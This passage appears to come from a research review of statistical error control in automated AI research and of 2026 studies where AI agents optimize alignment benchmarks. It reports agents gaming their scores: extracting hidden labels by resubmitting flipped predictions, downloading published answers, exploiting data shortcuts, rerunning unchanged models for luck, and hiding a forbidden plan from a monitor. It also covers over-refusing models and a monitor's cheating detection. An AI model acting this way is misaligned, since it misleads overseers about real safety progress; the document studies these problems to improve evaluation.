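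Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the stagnation to inconsistent, noisy evaluation, not to memorization of the data. Results kept improving when they chose the final program by its score on the 10% of examples that guided the search, whereas overfitting to those examples should have made results steadily worse. Choosing by the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. But the protocol changed the data split and the scorer at the same time, so the comparison does not show how much of the harm came from lucky splits and how much from faulty scoring code.

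One example of faulty code came from a competition to predict which of two chatbots' answers people preferred. An agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. A search that relies on such scores would keep this program as its best indefinitely, even though it did no better than chance on the real test. Retesting on new data with the same code would not reveal the problem.

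Brilliantov and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, which they did not test. The shortfall from picking the wrong candidate may grow with the number of different validation methods among the candidates rather than with the number of candidates.

AIRA2 doesn't rule out overfitting in longer searches. On tasks with slow training, a single agent gets through only about 1 to 20 candidates a day, so eight agents would score at most a few hundred in three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves expect that real overfitting could become a problem when agents have more compute. Hiding labels helps only if agents can't find them elsewhere, and on another benchmark one AIRA2 agent downloaded the published answers.

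### When the target is not a larger sample

In the Kaggle and agent studies, the final test data came from the same source as the validation data, so these studies are good evidence only about the part of the gap that fresh questions would remove. They suggest that this part stays far below the worst case in ordinary searches.

Even that evidence comes from Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, while the safety benchmarks in Anthropic's agent study averaged around 200. At a failure rate of 30%, a score has a standard error of 0.6 points with 5,000 questions and 3.2 points with 200. Under one-bit feedback with the same limits on attempts and improvements, a test of 400 questions would guarantee a score's accuracy only to within 8 to 17 points.

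Thresholdout and the Ladder keep the reported score close to the score on an unlimited number of questions of the same kind, but none of the methods in this section reduces systematic error.

Compressing a method into a short prompt and rebuilding the model from it can show that the agent did not memorize the test questions, but not that the questions measure the right thing. For example, a model that rejects every correction scores well on any test where the scripted user is always wrong. "Train the model to reject every correction" is far shorter than 32 tokens, and a fresh agent could rebuild the method from it. The new model would score just as well on new questions from the same test.

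AIRA2's protocol is still worth copying, because scoring bugs and inconsistent evaluation also affect safety searches. But the data for the final choice should come from a different test, because a random tenth of the same benchmark misses the same problems as the rest.

Recht and colleagues found that image models kept almost the same order on harder images, which gives some reason to hope that a ranking can hold when the test changes. Sycophancy scores may be less stable, because format changes affected models differently in Gupta and colleagues' audit.

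## Controlling false discoveries in large automated sweeps

Suppose agents try 1,000 methods for making a chat model less sycophantic. Fifty of them lower the caving rate by 4.4 points, and the other 950 do nothing. The team tests each method on 400 questions and accepts every method with a *p-value* below 5%. (The p-value is the chance that a useless method would score at least this well by luck.) A gain of 4.4 points passes this test about 60% of the time, so the team accepts about 30 of the 50 real improvements. It also accepts 5% of the 950 useless methods, or about 47, so 61% of its 77 discoveries are false.

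Many of the discoveries are false because real improvements are rare, even though each test works as intended. If half of the 1,000 methods worked, 300 of those and 25 useless ones would pass, and only 8% of the discoveries would be false.

Unless a team deploys only the highest scorer, and doesn't combine, publish or build on everything else that passed, it cannot ignore this problem. Agents that improve themselves step by step cannot ignore it either, because every accepted change becomes part of the system they change next.

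### Bonferroni

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false discovery in a set of tests. If none of the methods work, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false discovery, and 100 tests have a chance above 99% (Sargsyan, 2025, *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*).

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, a method then needs a p-value below 0.00005, and the chance of any false discovery is at most 5%. However, the stricter threshold misses many real improvements. With 400 questions, a method needs a measured gain of at least 8.9 points to pass, and a method with a real gain of 4.4 points passes about 2% of the time. The team would find about one of its 50 real improvements.

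More questions solve this, and fewer than one might expect. An ordinary two-sided 5% test with 80% power needs a true gain of 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, and Bonferroni for 1,000 tests raises the 1.96 to 4.06. The number of questions grows with the square of the total:

(4.06 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 3.1

A thousand tests need about three times as many questions per method as one test, and a million tests need about five times as many. The number grows slowly because the tails of the normal distribution are so thin that a slightly higher threshold excludes most scores that are high only by chance. The sweep above needs a larger increase because its test is one-sided and has only 60% power to begin with. Keeping that power under a Bonferroni correction takes 4.8 times as many questions, or about 1,900 per method.

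### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A team that accepts dozens of methods can usually live with a few false ones. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, counted as zero when there are none. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that keeps this rate below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
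2. Compare the kth smallest with k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and accept the methods with the k smallest p-values.

With 1,000 tests and q = 10%, the limits are 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.0002 for the next, and so on. If 49 p-values lie below 0.0049, luck alone would put about 1,000 × 0.0049 = 4.9 there, so roughly 10% of the 49 are false discoveries. The threshold therefore becomes looser when many methods work.

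The table gives approximate expected numbers of real and false discoveries in the example.

| Rule | 400 questions, real | 400 questions, false | 1,600 questions, real | 1,600 questions, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 5% | 30 | 47 | 49 | 47 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 10% | 4 | 0.4 | 44 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 0.05 | 23 | 0.05 |

With 400 questions per method, neither correction finds more than a few of the 50 real improvements. With 1,600, Benjamini-Hochberg finds nearly all of them, but testing all 1,000 methods takes 1.6 million answers. Testing every method on 400 questions, then retesting only the 77 that pass at the 5% level on 1,600 new questions each, takes about 524,000. Applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the new results alone leaves about 29 real improvements and 2 false ones.

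### Tests that arrive one at a time

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can accept any method, but an agent that builds on its last success has to decide about each method as it comes, often without knowing how many more will follow. *Alpha-investing*, introduced by Foster and Stine, handles this by keeping an allowance of tolerated error. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery restores some.

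Sargsyan works through a widely used version called LORD, with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%. The first test has a threshold of 0.00027. Its p-value of 0.00009 passes, which raises the next threshold to 0.00247. The second p-value, 0.048, would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails here, and the threshold drops to 0.00057. In a simulated stream of 2,000 hypotheses, a fixed 5% threshold gave an FDR of 41%, while LORD kept it near 1%, well below its target.

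The budget can run out in practice if discoveries are rare. With Sargsyan's settings, an agent whose first 99 tests find nothing faces a threshold of about 0.000002 on the hundredth, far stricter than the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests. The later methods LORD++, SAFFRON and ADDIS use the budget more efficiently, and *SCORE* (2026) also returns budget when a result more than clears its threshold.

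LORD's guarantee also requires the p-values of useless methods to be independent of all the others. They aren't independent when agents score every method on the same questions, because an easy set of questions lowers many p-values together. If a program has used the test data in training, its p-value is wrong and no correction can repair it. Sargsyan therefore runs agent-written code in a sandbox without the test data, although an agent could still load a public benchmark from a software library.

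### Evidence as a bet

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that works better under these conditions. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the method is useless, so a large e-value is evidence that the method works. One way to get an e-value is to bet against the method being useless. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses such a bet to decide whether a self-modifying agent should keep a change. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and only questions that exactly one version gets right count. The stake starts at 1, grows by 50% each time only the new version is right, and shrinks by 50% each time only the old version is right. The agent accepts the change if the stake reaches 20.

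If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of these contests, so the stake cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the agent checks the stake, which makes the test *anytime-valid*. With an ordinary 5% test, by contrast, checking five times and stopping at the first pass raises the chance of a false discovery to about 14%.

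ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own instructions, using 40 questions to judge each change and 120 others to check the decisions afterwards. In one set-up, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, and removing it was a large real improvement. An agent that kept every change with a higher score accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement in all five runs. When no real improvement was available, the agent that kept every higher-scoring change accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. That agent's needless changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points.

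These were large effects, and PACE is weaker on small ones. It bets half its stake each time, so the stake grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ. In the earlier example of a 3-point gain, the new version did better on 12% of the questions and worse on 9%, so it wins only 57% of those on which they differ. The stake therefore usually shrinks, and the agent will probably reject the change however many questions it asks. If PACE bet a seventh of its stake each time, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 1,400 questions. The best bet size depends on the size of the gain, which the team doesn't know beforehand, so some methods spread the stake over several bet sizes.

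PACE also limits errors only for each change separately. Applied to the 950 useless methods in the example, its guarantee would allow 47 false discoveries. ZayxShawn also tested an online FDR correction but rejected it as too conservative because it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

### One error budget for a whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SGM, a system that limits the chance of even one false acceptance in an entire run. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test. The kth test gets an error level of δ/(k(k + 1)), so the levels add up to at most δ however long the run lasts. Each candidate is tested on new data that an agent can't have used to design it, which avoids the feedback problem of a reused test.

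In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 searches of 40 rounds each over settings for a numerical method. Accepting whatever did better in a quick screening led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of the searches. SGM had none and solved more tasks in the end (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at a plain 5% level also produced no false acceptances, with fewer evaluations than SGM.

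In the paper's other simulations, SGM made fewer false acceptances than separate 5% tests but ended with worse performance in all four settings. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones. The significance level also becomes stricter quickly as more tests are run. A gain of 0.10 on the paper's scale passes 28.7% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the level used for the tenth test.

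Wu and colleagues also distinguish certifying a finished model from certifying a training method. The test for a finished model compares it with the old model on newly drawn questions. A team that keeps only the method has to compare fresh training runs instead, which takes more compute.

### Counting every possible history

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE, a system that uses a single test set for the whole search. The agent never sees a score on this set. After each round, it learns only whether REUSE promoted one of its K candidates, and which one.

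The agent's later ideas can then depend on the test questions only through this list of decisions. If there were p promotions in the first t − 1 rounds, the rounds in which they happened and the winning candidates could have combined in C(t − 1, p) × K^p ways, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. Each such history leads to particular candidates, which it would have produced whatever the test questions were. REUSE sets aside part of its error budget α for every candidate under every history:

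error level = α × w × v/(C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1))

where w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) spread the budget over rounds and promotions. With a probability of at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is then a real improvement on questions of the same kind.

With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, each candidate in the first round gets an error level of 0.0016. In round 100, after three promotions, the level is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest gain the test can reliably detect as √(2d × ln(2/error level)/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share on which the two systems' results differ. If d is 10%, a test with 2,000 questions can reliably detect gains of about 2.7 points or more in the first round and 6.0 points or more in round 100. With 400 questions, these minimum gains rise to 6.0 and 13.5 points. In the sycophancy example, fewer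 than one candidate in 700 would have a large enough gain to be reliably detected, even in the first round.

In the experiment, a small language model tuned a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. It proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. Sun and colleagues repeated the search with 30 random seeds for each rule. They tested every promotion afterwards on 50,000 separate examples and counted it as false if it brought no gain. The table gives the results for a test set of 2,000 examples.

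| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of up to eight | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

With 10,000 examples, picking the highest score made 71 false promotions and REUSE none, and both ended with a gain of 7.19 points.

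REUSE avoided Bonferroni's poor result partly because it had more data. Its agent used scores on a development set of 20,000 other examples to learn and to filter its ideas, so it submitted only about four candidates per run to the protected test. A variant that used the protected test in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, although none were false. The benchmarks in Anthropic's agent study are too small to spare questions for a development set.

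The false promotions also did little harm here. Picking the highest score reached the same final gain as REUSE, and its worst single promotion lost 0.89 points. REUSE made fewer changes and gave a more accurate score. Its final system's gain on the test set exceeded the real gain by 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 for picking the highest score. In a search for safer models, making fewer changes helps even when the final gain is the same, because every needless change can have side effects that the safety test misses.

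### Tolerating small losses

A limit on the chance of any false acceptance becomes very strict in long runs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. Its system, TRUST, builds on *e-GAI* (2025), a version of alpha-investing that uses e-values. TRUST sets the error level for each test in proportion to one plus the number of updates accepted so far. After nine acceptances, one more mistake would make up only a tenth of the total, so the tenth update can pass on weaker evidence. A language model also uses the history to allocate more of the error budget to promising candidates. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good these allocations are, because each is fixed before the test begins.

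In six combinations of model and task, with five runs of 30 rounds each, accepting every higher score led to an average of 45.6% false updates, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The average final gains were much closer, at 23.6 points for accepting every higher score, 22.4 for PACE and 24.8 for TRUST. One of the two SGM versions tested never accepted an update, and the other accepted a total of three across the 30 runs.

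TRUST's formal guarantee is looser than these results suggest. With the main settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to be bad, where bad means lowering the true score by at least 10 points. Candidates in the sycophancy example hardly ever differ by that much, so the guarantee would offer almost no protection there. Small losses can also add up over many accepted updates, a problem that medical statisticians call bio-creep. A safety team would need a much smaller tolerance, and therefore many more questions.

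The four systems also treat reused questions differently.

| System | What it limits | How it deals with reused questions |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting each useless change | Makes no formal allowance |
| SGM | The chance of any false acceptance in a run | Draws a new sample for each test |
| REUSE | The chance of any false acceptance in a run | Hides scores and covers every possible history |
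| TRUST | The expected share of bad updates among those accepted | Assumes an upper limit on the bias from reuse |

The team has to choose TRUST's limit on the bias, and Gao, Qi and Cui give no way to estimate it from data.

All four need a lot of evaluation for small improvements. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far a system can reliably improve itself.

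Companies that test product changes also face an open-ended stream of experiments. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) adapts an e-value method called e-LOND to tests in which nobody knows in advance how many variants there will be.

### Searching for behaviours

Automated sweeps can also look for flaws in a model. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had language models search other models for patterns of behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. A false discovery here is a reported pattern that doesn't exist. Five existing search methods, which let the searching model judge its own findings, had estimated false discovery rates between about 40% and 95%.

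Madras and colleagues first added a statistical check. They used half of the queries for the search and the other half to test each claimed pattern on new answers. They then applied e-BH, a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. It accepts the k patterns with the largest e-values if the smallest of these, multiplied by k, is at least the number of tests divided by the tolerated false discovery rate. With 100 tests and a tolerance of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 1,000, while ten discoveries need only 100 each. The check brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

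Much of that loss comes from having to fix the number of tests in advance. The paper's new method, DISCO, instead uses the number of patterns the search tested. To make this valid, it stops collecting data on a pattern once the evidence is strong enough or after a few rounds. In the strictest version, the searching model receives only rough categories of evidence and never the target model's answers. On text tasks, DISCO found 7.1 patterns per search that held up on retesting, compared with 4.4 for the closest method with the same guarantee. On image tasks, the numbers were 6.9 and 4.1.

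Madras and colleagues could get new answers from a fixed model whenever they needed them, so their search never ran out of fresh data. For a team comparing training methods, fresh data requires training more models and usually getting new questions as well.

### What a certificate covers

Under these guarantees, a "real improvement" is a higher expected score on questions like those in the test, even if the increase comes from systematic error. ZayxShawn notes that PACE cannot certify improvements that its questions don't measure, and Wu and colleagues write that SGM "cannot repair a misspecified objective".

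Suppose another 50 of the 1,000 methods also raise the sycophancy score by 4.4 points, but by teaching the model to reject every correction. With 1,600 questions and a tolerated FDR of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg accepts about 46 methods that make the model less sycophantic, 46 that make it stubborn and 9 that do nothing. The false discovery rate is 9% for the score and about 55% for actual sycophancy. More questions would not help, because the methods that reduce sycophancy and those that make the model stubborn would all pass every time.

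DISCO has the same limitation. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may not generalize beyond the way the search generated its prompts.

### Whether a method helps, and how much

A stricter test gives stronger evidence that a method helps, but it can make the estimate of how much it helps less accurate. In the opening example with 400 questions, a method must score at least 8.9 points to pass Bonferroni, while the methods that work have a true gain of only 4.4. A method that passes almost certainly works, but its score is at least twice its true gain.

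The same is true of the single highest scorer. If a team takes the best of the 1,000 methods without correction, that method is one of the 50 real improvements about 95% of the time, and its score averages about 9.5 points. So in this example, the usual practice of keeping the winner nearly always finds a method that works, but the winner's score is on average more than twice its real effect.

REUSE decides on promotions and also certifies a minimum total gain with high confidence, by adding up a cautious lower limit for each promotion. In ten runs with 2,000 test examples, the certified gain averaged 0.7 points and the real gain 6.4. The certified minimum is correct, but a fresh test of the final system would estimate the gain far better.

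## What automated alignment researchers have achieved and where their scores misled

AI agents ran searches of this kind on real alignment problems several times in 2026, and their best methods usually beat those of the human researchers used as a baseline. Measuring the gap between score and actual safety requires testing the winning method again, in the same units as the score, on a test that wasn't used to choose it. Few of the studies include such a test, so we have to estimate the size of the gap mostly from side experiments.

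### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported on nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on a weaker model's often mistaken labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model)/(strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

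A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000.

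Each agent worked in a sealed environment without the test labels and sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR and accepted unlimited submissions. The 0.97 is therefore the best of a very large number of scores on one test set, which Wen and colleagues say was in effect a validation set. They report no score for the winner on fresh preference questions, so readers cannot calculate the gap on the main task from their data.

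Unlimited scoring also let the agents extract the hidden labels. An agent can submit its predictions, flip one and submit again. The version with the higher PGR has the correct label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. In an invented case with 1,000 test examples and a 20-point difference in accuracy between the weak model and the fully trained strong one, each corrected label would add 0.005 to the PGR, so correcting five would hardly matter. But a thousand extra submissions would reveal every label. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

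On two other tasks, judging mathematical solutions and computer programs, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak model. In mathematics, they chose the most frequent answer to a problem, which was usually right. For programs, they sorted the programs by which language model had written them, since some models were right more often than others. They also ran the programs against their own tests. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns from the data, but they had not predicted any of these methods.

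Methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on the study's out-of-distribution test, because its problems, though different and mostly harder, contained the same patterns. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the difference between the optimized score and true quality the *proxy-quality gap*, and notes that each of these tricks defeated a protection meant to keep the gap small. For example, running the programs got around the sealed environment.

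Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues ran the main search only on the preference task, which was harder to game, and used the other two to check whether the winning methods transferred.

That check is the closest thing in the study to an independent test. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, adjusting settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's poor untrained guesses there.

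The agents' lead over the human baseline is probably mostly real, since luck on the preference test would not have carried over to mathematics. The fall from 0.97 to 0.47 does not measure the gap between score and actual safety, because code is a different task and no method did well on it. If the researchers chose the new settings using the same scores they report, a little selection bias remains in the transfer results too.

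The researchers also tried one method with Anthropic's production training system, on a preference dataset for Claude Sonnet 4. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical post describes a different one, which estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct and had scored 0.78 in the search. If the post is right, the most effective method, which scored 0.97, has not been tried in production. Wen and colleagues blame the weak signal they got from the larger model and suspect that a better way of asking for its preferences would help. One trial of one method is little evidence about the others, but it is the only result from anything like real use.

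### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave their agents fewer openings. In their August 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents submitted trained models instead of lists of predictions, which shuts off the label trick, and never saw a test question. They also had to improve on several benchmarks at once. For each benchmark the evaluator computes the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

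share closed = (new score − untrained score)/(perfect score − untrained score)

If a model caves 30% of the time before training and 24% after, the method has closed 20% of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect score. The agents maximize the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 60%, 40% and 5% have an arithmetic mean of 35% but a geometric mean of 23%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting level scores zero, so gaming one benchmark and ignoring the others doesn't help.

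The geometric mean also magnifies noise on the hardest benchmark. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the distance to a perfect score on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, and its overall score of 26.4% implies about 8% on the third. With 200 questions and a starting failure rate of 30%, one standard error is 3.2 points, or about 11% of that distance. One standard error of good luck on the third benchmark would raise the overall score from 26% to about 35%, and one of bad luck would reduce it to zero. A search over 150 methods will favour those that were lucky on whichever benchmark is hardest to improve.

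The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. The human researchers had up to eight hours per idea and no feedback from experiments, and there were only about four human ideas per failure, compared with about 150 from the agents. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

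According to Anthropic's summary, the reported run on deception closed 82% of the gap, while the average over several runs was 85%, so the reported run was not unusually lucky. But each run's figure is the maximum of its own search, so averaging them does not remove the winner's curse.

Chen and colleagues used two further tests to see whether the methods work more broadly. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. This result is independent because the benchmark played no part in the ranking. They then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods, so it became a validation set for everything that followed.

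The final test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test, and tries to draw out the bad behaviour. A judge rates the worst thing the model did from 1 to 10. The main experiment did not use Petri to select methods. Models trained with the chosen methods had better ratings than untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, including models up to 4.7 times larger, which had to be trained afresh.

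This is the best-designed test in any of these studies, and it supports the claim that the improvements are real. It doesn't measure the size of the gap, because a rating from 1 to 10 can't be subtracted from a percentage. It can also share the benchmarks' flaws, because the instructions for each audit specify the behaviour that the benchmarks measure. If a benchmark defines sycophancy too narrowly, the audit probably does too.

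The check on general ability was much weaker. It rejected a method only if the resulting model scored clearly below the original on a capability benchmark, and with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, that takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions precisely, fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten almost certainly isn't, even though some of the runs share a model and therefore a starting measurement. The agents' safety gains came with a loss of ability that the check had too few questions to detect.

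### Climbing a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues report the clearest measurement of a gap in an appendix, where they let each team of agents optimize a single benchmark. The first team worked on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output. Its winning method closed 70.9% on the benchmark the team had optimized. After retraining, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% on the other two prompt-injection benchmarks.

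That is a gap of 69 to 83 percentage points, in the same units, on tests that were not used in the selection. Almost all of it must be systematic error, because noise from a few hundred questions is far smaller.

They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents each. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, and 453 of them went through training and scoring.

| Benchmark the team climbed | Share closed by the median agent's best method | Average change on three unseen refusal benchmarks |
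|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | within 0.03 of zero |

The last column is a change in score on a 0-to-1 scale, so these figures can't be subtracted from each other. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but almost none of it carried over. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, the methods that closed the most of the gap also refused harmless requests. On HarmBench, the methods that a separate check rejected for this reason had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

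Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimize for as many benchmarks as possible. However, the two experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of benchmarks. The benchmarks in the main runs also differed in format and origin, and four benchmarks built the same way might have worked no better than one.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026), a smaller study, contains a similar contrast. It describes an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, generates many variations of it, and trains a model on them. The agent tries 30 combinations of settings and data and uses a validation set to choose among them. The final test uses whole held-out categories of generated questions that differ from the training ones.

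On that final test, the agent brought the sycophancy failure rate of Qwen-2.5-7B down to 5.3%. On an established sycophancy benchmark, the fine-tuned model still failed 42% of the time, down from 68%. The model improved on both tests, but someone who saw only the first figure would think the problem was nearly solved. The final test was independent of the selection in the ordinary sense, because its questions were new. But the same system wrote the questions and the same judge graded the answers, so training and testing were based on the same idea of what sycophancy looks like. The outside benchmark may also be harder, which would explain part of the difference.

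The agent's test did check for an error that many sycophancy benchmarks miss, in which the model rejects a valid correction. The model made this error in only 1.1% of the test conversations where the user rightly corrected it.

### The top of the leaderboard

If the score still tracked safety at the top of the leaderboard, the winner should be safer than a method from the middle. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures. They ranked the methods that had a positive score and had passed the capability check, took four from different positions, and ran 100 Petri audits on each. Lower ratings are safer.

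| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the safety gain came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points. For deception, the winner did slightly worse than the middle method, but the uncertainty on that difference is about ±0.9, so the data are consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss and neither show overoptimization nor rule it out.

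If the errors had been normal, as in the sycophancy example, the curve would have been a straight line. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations but no experiment to distinguish them. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or the returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat on a linear one. Because the ranking covers only the finished search, it doesn't show how the winner's audit rating changed as the number of methods grew from 10 to 150, which would be the most useful curve to have.

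Another appendix has a pair of searches in which a better score went with a worse audit. The researchers repeated the sycophancy search with a judge that let through only proposals it rated as sufficiently novel. This search ended with a higher score than the original, but under Petri its winner was less safe than the original winner and only just safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the novelty rule gave about the same score as before and a much safer model. With one run of each kind, this could be chance, but in neither case did the difference in score predict the difference in the audit.

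Comparisons between searches are unreliable. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' set-up one at a time, the best sycophancy score after 150 methods ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%. But they say that results vary more between repeated runs of the same set-up than between different set-ups.

The curve of the best score so far is also weaker evidence of progress than it looks. On average, the agents reached 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search. By the formula for the expected maximum, the best of 37 random draws is about 80% as high as the best of 150, so a search that learned nothing could produce much the same curve. The agents did learn something, since their later methods tended to score higher than their earlier ones, but the curve can't show this because it never goes down.

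### Searches that climb the audit itself

In the main experiment Petri was the test. In three larger runs it was the metric, and there no independent test remained.

The most ambitious run used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only write training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and none was allowed to make any of the ten failures significantly worse. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

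The 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search, while the 72% belongs to a model that presumably went through no such selection on this audit. The real difference is therefore probably larger than 7 points. How much larger depends on the noise in a single audit and on what the audit fails to measure, and Chen and colleagues report neither. They could easily have checked by running a different audit on both models, using scenarios that the agent had not optimized against. They also did not test whether the gains survive further training on other tasks.

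In the two other runs, twelve agents worked for a week on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Every submission went through 548 hostile conversations, rated on ten kinds of harm. The average harm rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. The published figures come from a final re-audit, which may have removed some of the luck in the search scores, but it used the same kind of audit as the search.

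An additional check rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original did. In the 32-billion run, the best accepted submission scored 21.6, and every submission that scored higher, up to 48.0, failed this check.

The winners barely passed the limit on unjustified refusals. On a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusals, the original 32-billion-parameter model rated 1.011 and the winner 1.047. The winner passed only because the lower end of its uncertainty interval equaled the limit of 1.024 rather than exceeding it. The larger winner cleared its limit by 0.001. Picking the highest scorer among models that pass a noisy check tends to select one that was lucky on both the check and the score. The best guess is that both models refuse harmless requests very slightly more often than before.

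In the 72-billion run, none of the last 112 of 227 submissions beat the best earlier one. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, because if the submissions had been random draws of equal quality, the best would have come in the first half about half the time.

### How the agents tried to raise their scores

After the main experiment, a monitor read the transcripts of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and rated each part for suspicion. Claude Opus 4.8 then read every flagged transcript in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4% of all methods. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score; one agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases it had written training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of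 these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported winner.

The figure depends on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning. For this reason, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but doubts that this will stay true of future models.

Removing the 26 reruns does little to reduce selection bias, however. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Like a rerun, an honest small variation on the leading method gives another chance at a lucky score, and no monitor would flag it, because varying the leading method is ordinary research.

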